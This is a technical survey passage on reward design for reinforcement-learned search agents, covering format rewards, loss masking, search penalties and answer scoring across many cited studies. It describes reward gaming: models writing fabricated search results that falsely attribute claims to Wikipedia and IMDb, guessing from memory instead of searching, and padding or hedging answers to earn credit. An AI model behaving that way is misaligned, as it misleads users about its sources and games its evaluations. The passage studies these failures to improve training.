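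The formula itself also accounts for part of the faster convergence. If every rollout is well-formed and a share p of the answers is right, the average reward is λ_f + (1 − λ_f)·p. A model that gets 40% of answers right would then average 0.52 with λ_f at 0.2 and 0.88 with λ_f at 0.8. Jayadas and colleagues measured a similar gap. At their first measurement, the models trained with the three rewards had nearly the same exact-match rate, between 4.5% and 4.8%, but their average reward ranged from 0.045 to 0.113.

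### A small bonus for wrong answers

Two of the three rewards in that experiment were exact match alone and F1 alone. The other adds a small floor to F1, which Jayadas and colleagues took from ReSearch:

- the F1 score, if it is above 0
- 0.1, if F1 is 0 and the rollout is well-formed
- 0, if F1 is 0 and the rollout is malformed

Here the format matters only when the answer shares no words with the reference, so a right answer in a bad format keeps its full score. A twenty-word answer that shares one word with a two-word reference has an F1 of 0.09, so it earns slightly less than a well-formatted answer that shares none. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes a similar small reward, for episodes that end with an incorrect answer, as widely used.

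Jayadas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO on Musique questions, in groups of five rollouts, and tested it on seven question sets. Its average exact match was 0.092 before training. Within the first 180 steps, the average over three seeds reached 0.307 with the floor, 0.305 with F1 alone and 0.271 with exact match alone. The exact-match reward gave the lowest score for every seed. Compared with F1 alone, the floor changed the score by +0.9, +0.9 and −1.0 points in the three seeds, which is well within the noise.

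Partial credit for answers seems to have helped this model, while the format bonus added almost nothing to accuracy. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match did badly because so many groups had only zero rewards and so produced no update. They did not record the spread of rewards within groups, and they note that larger groups might fix the problem as well as partial credit does. They also chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the test questions, which inflates all the figures.

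The floor did change how the model behaved. With it, 5.0% of rollouts on multi-hop questions ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 alone and 22.8% for exact match alone. But among completed rollouts with two searches, the number of searches with the highest success rate, the model trained with the floor was right less often than the one trained with F1 alone (0.341 compared with 0.378). This comparison is loose because the completed rollouts are a different selection for each reward. A likely explanation is that the floor turned some unfinished rollouts into finished wrong answers.

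One reason the floor had little effect may be that Jayadas and colleagues used tool-call tags that Qwen3.5 already knew, whereas Search-R1 invented its own. When the format is familiar, a bonus for following it has less to teach the model. Leaving out the bonus can be harmful in other set-ups. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports that the model largely stopped answering when trained with plain F1, which gives a missing answer the same zero as a wrong one.

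### When a bad format stops the tools

Several papers from 2026 removed the format reward from systems that use tools other than plain text search, and most of these systems performed much worse without it. *Maestro* (2026) trains a 4B model to pass work to other models and skills. Without the format reward, the model often wrote a search block and an answer block in the same step, although the rules allow only one. The calls failed, so the small model answered by itself. Removing the format reward lowered accuracy more than removing the outcome reward did, because a model that makes valid but badly chosen calls still gets some help from its tools.

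*Atlas* (2026), another system that coordinates models and tools, fell from an average of 59.4% to 53.3% without its format reward, and to 56.3% without the reward for choosing the right tool. In *MetaForge* (2026), whose agent can also build new tools, the format reward was the most important of three auxiliary rewards. Both papers attribute the losses without the format reward to malformed tool calls, which leave later steps without the results they need.

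A format reward matters less when the format only wraps an answer. *STVG-R1* (2026), which trains a model to locate objects in video, found nearly identical training curves with and without a format reward, because its Qwen2.5-VL model already handled the think and answer tags. *TPRU* (2026) trained a 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL to understand sequences of events in images. Dropping the format reward lowered its scores on five measures by 1.1 to 4.7 points. These results, and the gap between base and instruct models in the *Empirical Study*, suggest that a format reward helps most when the model doesn't yet know the format and a formatting mistake stops it from using its tools.

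How strictly to score the format is a separate choice. *Search-P1* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three options on search agents built from Qwen2.5 instruct models: a "soft" format reward, a strict rule that gives zero reward for any violation, and no format reward. Accuracy rose fastest with the soft version. Under the strict rule, rewards stayed near zero early in training because the model made so many formatting errors. It made these errors despite being an instruct model, but Search-P1 also requires it to write out an explicit plan, so there was more format to get wrong. This evidence comes from training curves, and the main ablation doesn't give final scores for the three versions.

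Designers can also train the model on worked examples of the format before reinforcement learning starts. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, found that about half of the papers it tabulated did this, and that they reported more stable early training and quicker mastery of formats. The effect of this warm-up on the final model seems to depend on how demanding the format is. In *Evaluate-as-Action* (2026), standard reinforcement learning reached 33.1% without a warm-up and 33.5% with one, so the model eventually learned to make tool calls either way. The paper's own method, which requires the model to evaluate the results after every search, reached only 17.1% without a warm-up.

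Among these search experiments, the 14B runs from May 2025 are still the largest to compare training with and without a format reward. Jin and colleagues trained a 32B model, but they describe that run as using the format reward throughout. At 14B, adding the format reward raised the score by 2.3 to 2.9 points in three of the four pairs and lowered it by 2.0 in the other, which is too little evidence to show whether the benefit shrinks as models grow.

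## Documents that the model writes itself

A *fabricated document* is text that the model writes where search results should go. Song and colleagues saw this when their model filled document blocks without sending a query.

### Why a fabricated document can earn full reward

Suppose that a model in training, with exact match as its only reward, writes this:

`think[I need the founding year.] information[Citibank was founded in 1812, when James Madison was president.] answer[James Madison]`

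No search runs, but the right answer still earns a reward of 1. If other rollouts for the question failed, an update on all the text the model wrote makes it more likely to write the opening information tag and the invented sentence again. A false memory could lead the model to name the wrong president and get a reward of 0, but it would also get 0 if it answered directly from the same memory.

Writing the document may even improve the answer. In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models to write their own search results instead of using a search engine. They also trained models to reason step by step and answer without any search results. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average exact match over six question sets was 43.1% with self-written results and 38.6% with plain reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 35.2% and 26.5%. The prompts differed in other ways, so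 the documents may not explain the whole gap. But if writing a pretend search result helps a model recall facts, a reward for correct answers will favour fabrication over a direct guess.

The finished text is misleading because it appears to cite and cross-check sources, when all of it came from the model's memory. When asked who plays the mouse in *Alice in Wonderland*, the 3B model wrote search results that credited the answer, Barbara Windsor, to both Wikipedia and IMDb. It then wrote that it needed to verify this, issued another query, and wrote more results that attributed the same claim to the same two sources. Its answer matched the reference answer.

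A model can also answer correctly after writing a false document. The same model correctly answered that *Dictyosperma* and *Huernia* are both genera, after writing a result that placed *Dictyosperma*, a palm, in the asparagus family. In another of Fan and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Its invented results pointed to Andrzej Munk as the director with thinking mode on, and to Andrzej Wajda with it off. The model gave a wrong name for the mother in both modes.

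### Stopping generation when the query closes

In the Search-R1 loop, generation stops at a closing search tag, and the software adds the information block, including its tags, before the model continues. The model therefore can't write the results of its own query.

Without this stop, a model may well write the results itself. Fan and colleagues have the model do this by letting it generate the whole rollout in one pass. Their training prompt is nearly the same as Search-R1's, but it asks the model to return the results.

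Search-R1 does not stop generation at an opening information tag, so a model that opens an information block without having closed a query can fill the block with any text. R1-Searcher's software also pauses when a query closes. That pause can't prevent the failure that Song and colleagues report, in which the model writes documents itself without first closing a query.

Under the format rule against documents without a query, the checker from the *Empirical Study* accepts an information block only directly after a closed search block. In the Search-R1 loop, the software has already taken over from the model at that point. If the checker and the loop both work as described, an accepted rollout can't contain an information block that the model fabricated.

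The rule only reduces the reward after the model has fabricated a document, so the habit fades only if training suppresses it. Software could prevent the behaviour by also stopping generation at an opening information tag, or by barring the model from producing that tag.

All of these measures depend on tags. A model can still write "The search results show that Citibank was founded in 1812" inside a think block without having searched. The sentence doesn't trigger the software to stop, and the checker accepts it as reasoning.

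### What the loss mask does

The loss mask also concerns retrieved documents, but it has a different purpose. With I for Search-R1's token labels (1 for the model's own tokens, 0 for retrieved ones), the PPO objective for one rollout is

(1 / Σₜ I(yₜ)) · Σₜ I(yₜ) · min( ρₜ·Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aₜ )

where yₜ is the token at position t, and ρₜ and Aₜ are its probability ratio and advantage. The labels remove retrieved tokens from both the sum and the count that divides it. With GRPO, Jin and colleagues leave retrieved tokens out of the KL penalty as well.

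Retrieved text can make up much of a rollout. Jin and colleagues cap the model's response and the retrieved content at 500 tokens each. Without a mask, training on the retrieved tokens would have little to do with searching well, because a right answer would teach the model to recite the passages it had received and a wrong answer would teach it to avoid ordinary encyclopedia prose.

To measure the effect, Jin and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models with PPO, with and without the mask. The scores are exact match.

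| Question set | 7B, mask | 7B, no mask | 3B, mask | 3B, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.480 | 0.388 | 0.406 | 0.346 |
| TriviaQA | 0.638 | 0.567 | 0.587 | 0.484 |
| PopQA | 0.457 | 0.391 | 0.435 | 0.365 |
| HotpotQA | 0.433 | 0.325 | 0.284 | 0.241 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.382 | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.244 |
| Musique | 0.196 | 0.108 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| Bamboogle | 0.432 | 0.304 | 0.088 | 0.104 |
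| Average | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.303 | 0.262 |

With the mask, the 7B model did better on every set, by 6.1 to 12.8 points. The 3B model did better on five sets and slightly worse on Musique and Bamboogle, although Jin and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The table gives only one score per setting, but the 7B model's average gain of 8.8 points is unlikely to be chance, because it is well above the gaps between seeds that Jayadas and colleagues saw in their much smaller model. The 3B model's gain of 4.1 points is less certain.

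With the mask, the model can still write its own documents and gets the same reward for doing so, so the invented Citibank document would still earn a 1 under exact match. The mask may discourage fabrication indirectly, because without it, updates on successful rollouts train the model to write text that looks like search results. The comparison above covers only accuracy, so it can't show whether the mask has this effect.

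### When the mask follows the tags

Software can choose which tokens to mask by their origin or by their position. Search-R1 and *R-Search* (2025) both define the mask by origin. *R-Search* masks the retrieved documents but trains on the evidence that the model writes after reading them, because that text comes from the policy.

Song and colleagues say they designate the document tags as special tokens and mask them, so that retrieved text doesn't influence the loss. It isn't clear from this description whether their software locates documents by the tags or by a record of what it inserted. The difference matters only when the model fabricates a document.

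In this example, four rollouts of the Citibank question are scored with R1-Searcher's second-stage reward, and the rewards are normalised as in GRPO for simplicity. Two rollouts search and answer correctly, so each gets a reward of 1. The third searches but answers wrongly and gets 0. The fourth fabricates a document and answers correctly, so it gets 1 for the answer and −2 for the format, a total of −1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83, so the fabricating rollout gets an advantage of about −1.51. The table shows which of its tokens would receive that advantage.

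| Part of the fabricating rollout | Mask by origin | Mask by tags |
|---|---|---|
| The plan before the document | −1.51 | −1.51 |
| The opening document tag | −1.51 | none, if the mask includes the tags |
| The invented text | −1.51 | none |
| The reasoning after the document | −1.51 | −1.51 |
| The answer "James Madison" | −1.51 | −1.51 |

If the mask is set by tags, the update skips the invented text and penalizes a sensible plan and a right answer instead. If the mask also covers the tags themselves, the decision to open a document block gets no direct penalty either. Fabrication can still become rarer, but only if the model already searches properly in some of its rollouts. Successful rollouts that opened a query where this one opened a document make the query tag more likely at that point, which leaves less probability for the document tag.

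The same mask would also prevent direct reinforcement of fabricated documents. If exact match were the only reward and a fabricated document led to the right answer, training would reinforce the text around the document but not the document itself.

Fan and colleagues applied a mask of this kind to text they knew the model had written. They masked everything between the information tags, and report that accuracy improved and the models wrote more searches. Leaving the documents out of the update didn't stop the models from writing them. Their format reward encouraged document blocks, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a system that penalises them.

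Whether the mask improved accuracy also depended on the training method. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues trained on the test questions and replaced the reference answers with a majority vote among the model's own answers. Three of the four models did better without the mask. The largest gap was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 48.4% without the mask and 39.3% with it.

### Training on documents from a separate model

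A language model can also replace the search engine by design. This avoids paying a real search engine for the many queries that reinforcement learning needs. In ZEROSEARCH, Sun and colleagues use a separate model, the simulator, whose parameters stay fixed while the policy trains. The policy sends its queries to the simulator and receives five documents of about 30 words each. The loss mask covers these documents, since the policy didn't write them.

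To make the simulator's output resemble real results, Sun and colleagues collected queries and documents from a model's sessions with a real search engine and had a language model judge whether each document held enough information to answer its query. They then fine-tuned the simulator to write either useful or noisy documents, depending on one word in its prompt.

They made training harder as it went on. At step i of m, the probability of a noisy document is

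pᵢ = pₛ + (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1) · (pₑ − pₛ)

where pₛ and pₑ are the starting and final probabilities and b is 4 by default. If the probability goes from 0 to 0.5, it is still only about 0.17 halfway through training, and most of the rise comes late. For Qwen2.5-3B-Base, this schedule led to an average exact match of 34.5%, against 32.6% with a constant noise probability of 0.5.

The simulator's prompt also contains the question and its reference answer, so the simulator can write a useful document about a fact it couldn't supply on its own. This makes training easier in one respect than training with a real search engine, which may fail to find the answer. A policy could learn to rely too much on the simulated documents and then do badly with a real engine.

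Sun and colleagues tested for this by giving every trained model real Google results. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base with different sources of documents and measured average exact match over seven question sets:

| Source of documents in training | Score with Google |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 8.8% |
| Google | 32.8% |
| Fine-tuned 3B simulator | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuned 7B simulator | 33.5% |
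| Fine-tuned 14B simulator | 34.5% |
| 14B simulator, prompted but not fine-tuned | 31.5% |

The skill transferred well. Sun and colleagues also trained six models with both the 14B simulator and a real search engine, and each model scored higher with the simulator, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Any one of these gains could be noise, but it would be unusual for all six to favor the simulator by chance. Documents seem to be at least an adequate substitute for real search results during training when a separate model writes them with access to the reference answer.

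### Training on the model's own documents

In SSRL, short for self-search reinforcement learning, the policy writes the query, the results and the answer, without a second model or advance access to the reference answer. The reward is the four-case formula from the *Empirical Study*, with a format weight of 0.1. The policy generates search results token by token, just as a fabricating model does, but it is prompted to do so, and the people running the system know that no search took place.

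The table gives Fan and colleagues' average exact match scores for instruct models over six question sets. They tested the Search-R1 and ZEROSEARCH models with Google. For SSRL, the last column gives the scores when they replaced up to three of the model's own sets of results with real ones.

| Model | Search-R1 | ZEROSEARCH | SSRL, own documents | SSRL, real search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.2 | 28.5 | 35.2 | 41.9 |
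| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.1 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.9 | 37.5 | 30.2 | 47.9 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that models trained this way consistently beat models that rely on external search. Their scores support this only for the Llama instruct models. Both Qwen models and the base version of Llama-3.2-3B did worse from memory than the models with Google. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B beat ZEROSEARCH but trailed Search-R1 by 6 points.

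The question sets also favour answering from memory, because they date from 2017 to 2022 and most draw on Wikipedia, which is usually in language models' training data. On 200 questions from SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions from 2024, the four SSRL models answered between 2.7% and 7.0% correctly from memory and between 35% and 51% correctly with real search.

Three of the four models improved when they received real documents, so practice on self-written results taught them something about searching. But exact match for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best score from memory, fell from 48.0% to 33.2% on Natural Questions and from 54.4% to 36.6% on Bamboogle. Fan and colleagues had used rules to strip out patterns in the real results that the model's training text lacked, but they suggest that the results still differed too much from the ones it had learned to write.

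The models that learned from majority votes depended on memory even more. Real search slightly lowered the average for both models that Fan and colleagues tested, from 56.1% to 54.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 43.5% to 42.9% for Qwen2.5-3B. Fan and colleagues conclude that this training makes models rely too heavily on what they already know. On one question about a footballer's league goals, the Llama model wrote a search result about Daniel Sturridge and gave the correct answer, 76, although it wrongly wrote that he had moved to Liverpool from Manchester City rather than Chelsea. When given a real but unhelpful search result about record transfers, the model answered 105, which appears nowhere in the retrieved text.

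Fan and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the original model write the documents while they trained the policy. Average exact match dropped from 43.1% to 22.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 35.2% to 21.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. ZEROSEARCH's simulator is also frozen, but it was fine-tuned on real search results and is given the reference answer. In normal SSRL training, the model may get better at writing documents even though the mask excludes them from the update, because the same parameters produce the documents and the reasoning. If so, masking text based on its tags would not prevent a model that fabricates documents from getting better at it.

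## Skipped and needless searches

A model can also answer from memory without searching, which the checker from the *Empirical Study* allows. This is the right behaviour when the model knows the answer, but a lucky guess gets the same reward.

### Why a model stops searching

Suppose that the model searches with probability q on some kind of question. It answers correctly with probability s if it searches and with probability m if it relies on memory. With exact match as the reward, the average reward is q·s + (1 − q)·m. If a single adjustable score determines q through the usual logistic function, the policy gradient changes that score in proportion to

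q · (1 − q) · (s − m)

Training makes searching more likely only if s is larger than m. Early in training it may not be, because the model still writes poor queries and misreads the results, while it can already answer from memory.

Because of the factor q·(1 − q), a model that rarely searches learns very slowly that searching would help. The factor is 0.25 when the model searches half the time and about 0.01 when it searches 1% of the time. With 16 rollouts per question, as in R1-Searcher, a model that searches 1% of the time would not search in any rollout for 85% of the questions.

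Format penalties can add to the problem, because a rollout with searches has more blocks for the model to get wrong. Suppose the model gets each block it writes right 95% of the time. A direct answer has two blocks and passes the *Empirical Study* checker 90% of the time. A rollout with two searches needs six blocks from the model, plus two from the software, and passes 74% of the time. Under R1-Searcher's penalty of −2, formatting errors would lower the average reward by 0.20 for the direct answer and 0.53 for the searching rollout. The two searches would have to raise the F1 score by about 0.33 to make up the difference.

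Jin and colleagues saw a model get stuck in this way. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to write long chains of reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, under the same conditions as Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The distilled model struggled to start searching, which they attributed to its poor instruction following. With few successful searches early on, training had little to reinforce. With PPO, the distilled model learned slowly and reached an average exact match of 0.344, against 0.434 for the base model. With GRPO, its training collapsed, and it reached 0.100 against 0.420. The base model's scores come from runs with a format reward, so the distilled model presumably had one too. But the format reward gives the model no reason to start searching, because a direct answer already earns all of it.

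The training questions also have to make searching worthwhile. When Jin and colleagues trained a 3B model on a single question, it didn't learn to search with either algorithm, probably because it could memorise the answer. With 100 questions or more, it learned to search steadily.

### R1-Searcher's first stage

R1-Searcher's Llama model skipped retrieval when trained without the first stage. The paper doesn't report the same problem for its Qwen model.

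The first stage pays for searching directly. With n as the number of searches in a rollout, the reward is the sum of two parts:

- 0.5 if n is at least 1, otherwise 0
- 0.5 if the format is correct, otherwise 0

This stage does not reward the answer. Its 350 questions, 200 from HotpotQA and 150 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, were all of medium difficulty, meaning that a similar model had needed 10 to 20 attempts to answer each one. At 16 rollouts per question, that makes 5,600 rollouts, compared with about 130,000 in the second stage.

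Four possible rollouts of the Citibank question would earn the following:

| Rollout | For searching | For format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensible searches, "James Madison", well-formed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One search for "hello", answer "banana", well-formed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No search, "James Madison", well-formed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two sensible searches, "James Madison", malformed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

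A rollout gets the full reward for a single search, even a pointless one. This does little harm in a short first stage, because the aim is only to raise q so that later training has some searches to compare with answers from memory. The push to search is also limited, because a second search adds no reward and the advantages shrink towards zero once nearly every rollout scores 1.

Song and colleagues drop the search reward in the second stage. They don't spell out why, but keeping it would have rewarded needless searches. With the 0.5 reward still in place, a wrong answer after a search for "hello" would have scored 0.5, more than an answer from memory with an F1 of 0.4. A model that knew the answer would still have gained 0.5 by adding a useless search.

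After that, the model keeps searching only as long as searches improve its answers. Harder questions help sustain searching because they widen the gap between s and m. When Song and colleagues replaced the hardest training questions with medium ones, the Qwen model searched less, and its average cover exact match over three test sets was 58.8% instead of 60.8%. Both figures come from single runs, so the change in searching is more informative than the two-point difference in accuracy.

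Some systems pay for every additional search. Lin and colleagues list the retry reward of ReZero, a system meant to make models search more persistently:

R = 1 + γ + γ² + … , with one term per retry, if the format is valid, and 0 otherwise

With γ at 0.5, one retry earns 1, two earn 1.5 and three earn 1.75. Each further retry adds less than the last but still adds something, so on its own this reward would always favour one more search. Designers can also penalise skipped searches directly, as the F1+ reward in the next section does.

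### Training with a bad search engine

If models search because it improves their answers, a worse search engine should change how much they search. Jin and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base with PPO on four engines. One returned random passages, one used BM25, which matches the words of the query, and two used E5, which matches by meaning, with either an approximate or an exact search for the closest passages. Recall here measures how well the engine retrieved the right material. Both scores are averages over seven question sets.

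| Engine in training and testing | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 |

With random passages as search results, the model quickly learned to avoid searching. With BM25, it gradually searched more, which Jin and colleagues explain as making up for poor results with more queries. With E5, it made a moderate number of searches.

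The top row also gives a rough idea of how much reward a model can earn from memory once it has been trained to rely on it. The average of 0.241 is more than half the score with the best engine. On TriviaQA, the model scored 0.494 with random passages and 0.638 with exact E5, so it could earn most of the reward without any useful search. On Musique, it scored only 0.058 with random passages, compared with 0.196 with exact E5.

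Avoiding a useless search engine is sensible, but the habit could hurt the model's performance if it later gets a good one. Jin and colleagues tested the other three models with new engines, and the models performed well. With Google, the model trained on BM25 scored 0.496 on Bamboogle, and the one trained on exact E5 scored 0.560. The test did not include the model trained on random passages.

In May 2026, a researcher published a larger set of experiments, not peer-reviewed, that also included a search engine that returned nothing. The experiments retrained Search-R1 with 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, in base and instruct versions, using PPO or GRPO on Natural Questions or HotpotQA. The runs with broken search engines used only the 3B models and allowed up to three searches before the answer.

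When searches returned random documents, all three runs, which used base models, went from about 1.1 searches per question to none within about 150 training steps. When searches returned nothing, a base model trained with PPO on Natural Questions went from about 1.1 searches per question to 3.2. The instruct model in the same setup reached 4.5, then fell to zero when its output broke down. It could reach 4.5 because one turn could contain several queries. Other runs with empty results stayed near one search per question, at least until they collapsed.

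The gradient above explains most of the difference. Random documents mislead the model, so s falls below m and training reduces searching. Empty results neither help nor mislead it, so s is about equal to m and the average push on the search rate is about zero. The reward doesn't penalize queries either, so noise can move the search rate in either direction.

Both runs that changed went up, which noise doesn't explain. An empty result gives the model another turn to reason, and that may have helped a little, but this is a guess, and each setting had only one run.

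The same experiments suggest that many models learn a general rate of searching more than they learn to judge how much searching each question needs. Of the five 3B models that didn't vary their searching when the search engine worked, four were base models, and they made about one search whether the question was single-hop or multi-hop. The 7B models adjusted better, making 1.3 to 2.0 searches on single-hop questions and 2.0 to 2.9 on multi-hop ones.

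### Measuring both faults

Counting a model's searches can fail to reveal that it skipped one it needed. Song and colleagues describe a model they trained on worked examples instead of with rewards. Asked when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died, it wrongly decided from memory that the king was George III, not William IV, and searched for the date of George's death. That search would earn the full first-stage reward in R1-Searcher, even though the model had skipped the search it needed to identify the king.

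*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures searches step by step. A step is *over-search* if the model searches for something it could have worked out from its memory and the text so far. A step is *under-search* if the model doesn't search and gets a wrong result.

The test for over-search cut the rollout just before the query and added a sentence telling the model to answer from its own knowledge. If a second language model judged the new answer equivalent to the one the search had produced, the search counted as unnecessary. The test for under-search took each step without a search and compared its result with an answer from GPT-4o. Both tests were applied to the 7B Qwen versions of R1-Searcher and Search-R1 on four multi-hop datasets. On Musique, the number of searches was also compared with the number of facts, or hops, each question requires.

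| Measure | R1-Searcher | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps that were unnecessary | 20.2% | 27.7% |
| Steps without a search that went wrong | 63% | 34.0% |
| Musique questions with more searches than hops | 10.6% | 51.2% |
| Musique questions with fewer searches than hops | 21.8% | 8.8% |

R1-Searcher's training began with a reward for searching, yet it searched less than Search-R1, which never had one. The two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the reward, but an early reward for searching clearly doesn't guarantee that a model will search enough later.

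Both definitions overcount. The under-search rate counts every wrong step without a search, including reasoning mistakes that no document would have fixed. The over-search rate counts searches that confirmed a correct belief, even if the model had good reason to doubt it. Extra searches can also be a sign of difficulty. When Search-R1 made more searches than a Musique question had hops, it was right 17% of the time, compared with 31% when the numbers matched. It may have kept searching because it hadn't found what it needed.

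### Rewarding only confident searches

Wu, Zhang and colleagues noticed that rollouts with more confident queries tended to be right more often. They built this into a reward called β-GRPO. For each rollout with searches, they take the probability that the model gave to every token of its queries, including the search tags, and keep the lowest. The reward is

- 1 if the answer is right and this lowest probability is above a threshold β
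- 1 if the answer is right and the rollout has no searches
- 0 otherwise

The paper sets β to 0.4, so a correct Citibank rollout would score 0 if the model had given a probability of 0.3 to one word of either query.

Two training runs continued from the trained 3B Search-R1 model for 200 more steps, one with the plain answer reward and one with β-GRPO. The scores are exact match over seven question sets.

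| Measure | Plain GRPO | β-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average exact match | 0.309 | 0.344 |
| Over-search | 21.10% | 19.89% |
| Under-search | 42.04% | 34.71% |

Over-search barely changed. Under-search fell more, but part of that drop could come from better answers in general, since under-search is measured as an error rate. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 gave average scores of 0.341 and 0.336, so the choice of threshold made little difference.

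β-GRPO can bring skipping back because the threshold applies only to rollouts that search. An untrained model is unsure how to write a query, so many of its successful searches would score 0, while a lucky guess from memory would score 1. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training from scratch with this reward prevented the model from learning to search effectively, which is why they started from Search-R1.

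The threshold also makes long searches riskier. If each query independently has a 90% chance of clearing it, a rollout with three queries passes only 73% of the time. High confidence doesn't show that a search is needed, either. A model that always words its queries in the same familiar way can clear the threshold easily. In the paper's example, the trained model copied the question into the search block almost word for word, with a confidence of 0.99.

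### Discounting answers that used a search

A more direct remedy for needless searches is to pay less for them. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to answer questions about images, with one tool that searches by image and another that searches by text. The model could make at most two searches. The reward was

R = 0.9 · EM · k + 0.1 · format

where k is 1 if the model didn't search and a smaller number if it did.

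The reported "search penalty factor" is 0.1. Taken literally, this means k is 0.1, so a correct, well-formed answer after a search would earn only 0.19. If the factor is instead a 10% deduction, k is 0.9 and the same answer earns 0.91. The second reading is more plausible because the training reward was comparable to that of a run without the penalty, even though the model still searched often.

The value of k has a large effect on skipping. Searching earns more reward on average than answering from memory only when k·s is larger than m. If a search leads to the right answer 60% of the time (s = 0.6), searching earns more until memory is right 54% of the time when k is 0.9, but only until memory is right 6% of the time when k is 0.1.

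GRPO changes the effect again. Suppose that all eight rollouts in a group are well-formed. One is right from memory, three are right after a search and four are wrong:

| Value of k | Right from memory | Right after a search | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | +1.16 | +0.94 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | +2.62 | −0.20 | −0.51 |

Training still reinforces the successful searches when the discount is small, but when it is large, a single correct guess makes the advantage of those searches negative.

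Even the small discount can do harm when every answer is right. If one rollout answered without searching and the other seven searched, the discount is the only difference in reward, and normalization cancels out its size, as it does with a format bonus. The rollout that didn't search gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. This is useful if the model knew the answer, but harmful if it made a lucky guess.

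Training on a mix of questions offers some protection. Wu, Deng and colleagues used about 3,400 questions that needed a search and 1,600 that didn't. They had an earlier trained model attempt each question eight times and labelled the question search-free if any attempt succeeded without a search, so one lucky guess could mislabel a question here too.

The trained model averaged 54.6% accuracy over five test sets, as judged by GPT-4o, and used 67.1% of the searches it was allowed. The untrained model scored 51.6% when required to search twice. The trained model also searched more where searches were more likely to be needed. It used 88.5% of its allowance on MMSearch, which draws on recent news, and 42.5% on SimpleVQA, where the untrained model could already answer 38.4% of the questions without searching.

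Without either the discount or the balanced questions, the model's use of search rose to nearly 100% in training, with a slightly higher reward. The discount evidently reduced searching, but comparing the trained model with an untrained one doesn't show whether searching less lowered accuracy. The unreviewed experiments from May 2026 suggest that it can. When the prompt stated the search limit, one 3B model trained with PPO on HotpotQA cut its searches from 3.98 to 1.80 per question, and its score fell from 0.403 to 0.329. A similar model trained on Natural Questions cut its searches from 3.67 to 2.24 with no loss in score.

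*SAAS* (2026) argues against any uniform penalty on searches because it suppresses necessary ones too. Its own reward first estimates whether the current model needs to search for a given question. If not, it penalizes every search; otherwise, it penalizes only searches beyond the number in the shortest successful rollout. This protects the first searches on hard questions, but the shortest success may have relied on a guess. If that rollout found the year Citibank was founded and then correctly guessed the president, another rollout's second search to check would count as redundant.

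### Charging for long and repeated searches

Agents that browse the web for many rounds need a different kind of limit. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, the Agents-A1 Team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (2026) describes the training of a 35B agent that can make up to 300 tool calls in a rollout. Its search training rewards correct answers, as judged by a language model, and proper format, and it subtracts two penalties:

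- The efficiency penalty is zero for the first K rounds and then grows in proportion to the number of further rounds.
- The repetition penalty charges a small amount whenever the agent repeats a recent search query or reopens a recent web address, up to a maximum per rollout.

The free rounds are a sensible safeguard, because the penalty gives the agent no reason to skip its first searches. But once the agent has used up its free rounds and still lacks a fact, it may do better to guess. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each further round carries a penalty of c, another round is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than c. The team gives no values for K or the penalties, and no comparison with a run that lacked them, so it isn't possible to say how often this happens.

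Under GRPO, penalties also cause a problem when all eight rollouts for a question are correctly formatted but give wrong answers. Their rewards then differ only by the penalties, so the update favours the rollouts that stopped soonest. MMSearch-R1's discount avoids this because it applies only to correct answers. The Agents-A1 Team reduced the problem by choosing about 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly in some, but not all, of five attempts. But if the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, all eight rollouts will still be wrong about 17% of the time.

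The repetition penalty is less likely to cause skipping, since an agent can avoid it by trying a new query, or by changing one word of the old one if the software checks only for exact repeats. The rule about web addresses may penalize some useful work. The page-reading tool takes an address and a question and returns only the parts of the page relevant to that question. An agent that goes back to a long page with a second question is penalized, even though it has not yet seen the text it is asking for.

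## Padded, hedged and withheld answers

The answer reward influences how much a model writes between the answer tags after searching, what it does when it can't choose between two names, and whether it answers at all.

### What each score pays for

The reference answer to the Citibank question is "James Madison". The three scores treat a padded answer, a hedge and a near miss very differently:

| Text between the answer tags | EM | CEM | F1 |
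|---|---|---|---|
| James Madison | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 30-word sentence containing "James Madison" | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| James Madison or John Adams | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| James Monroe | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

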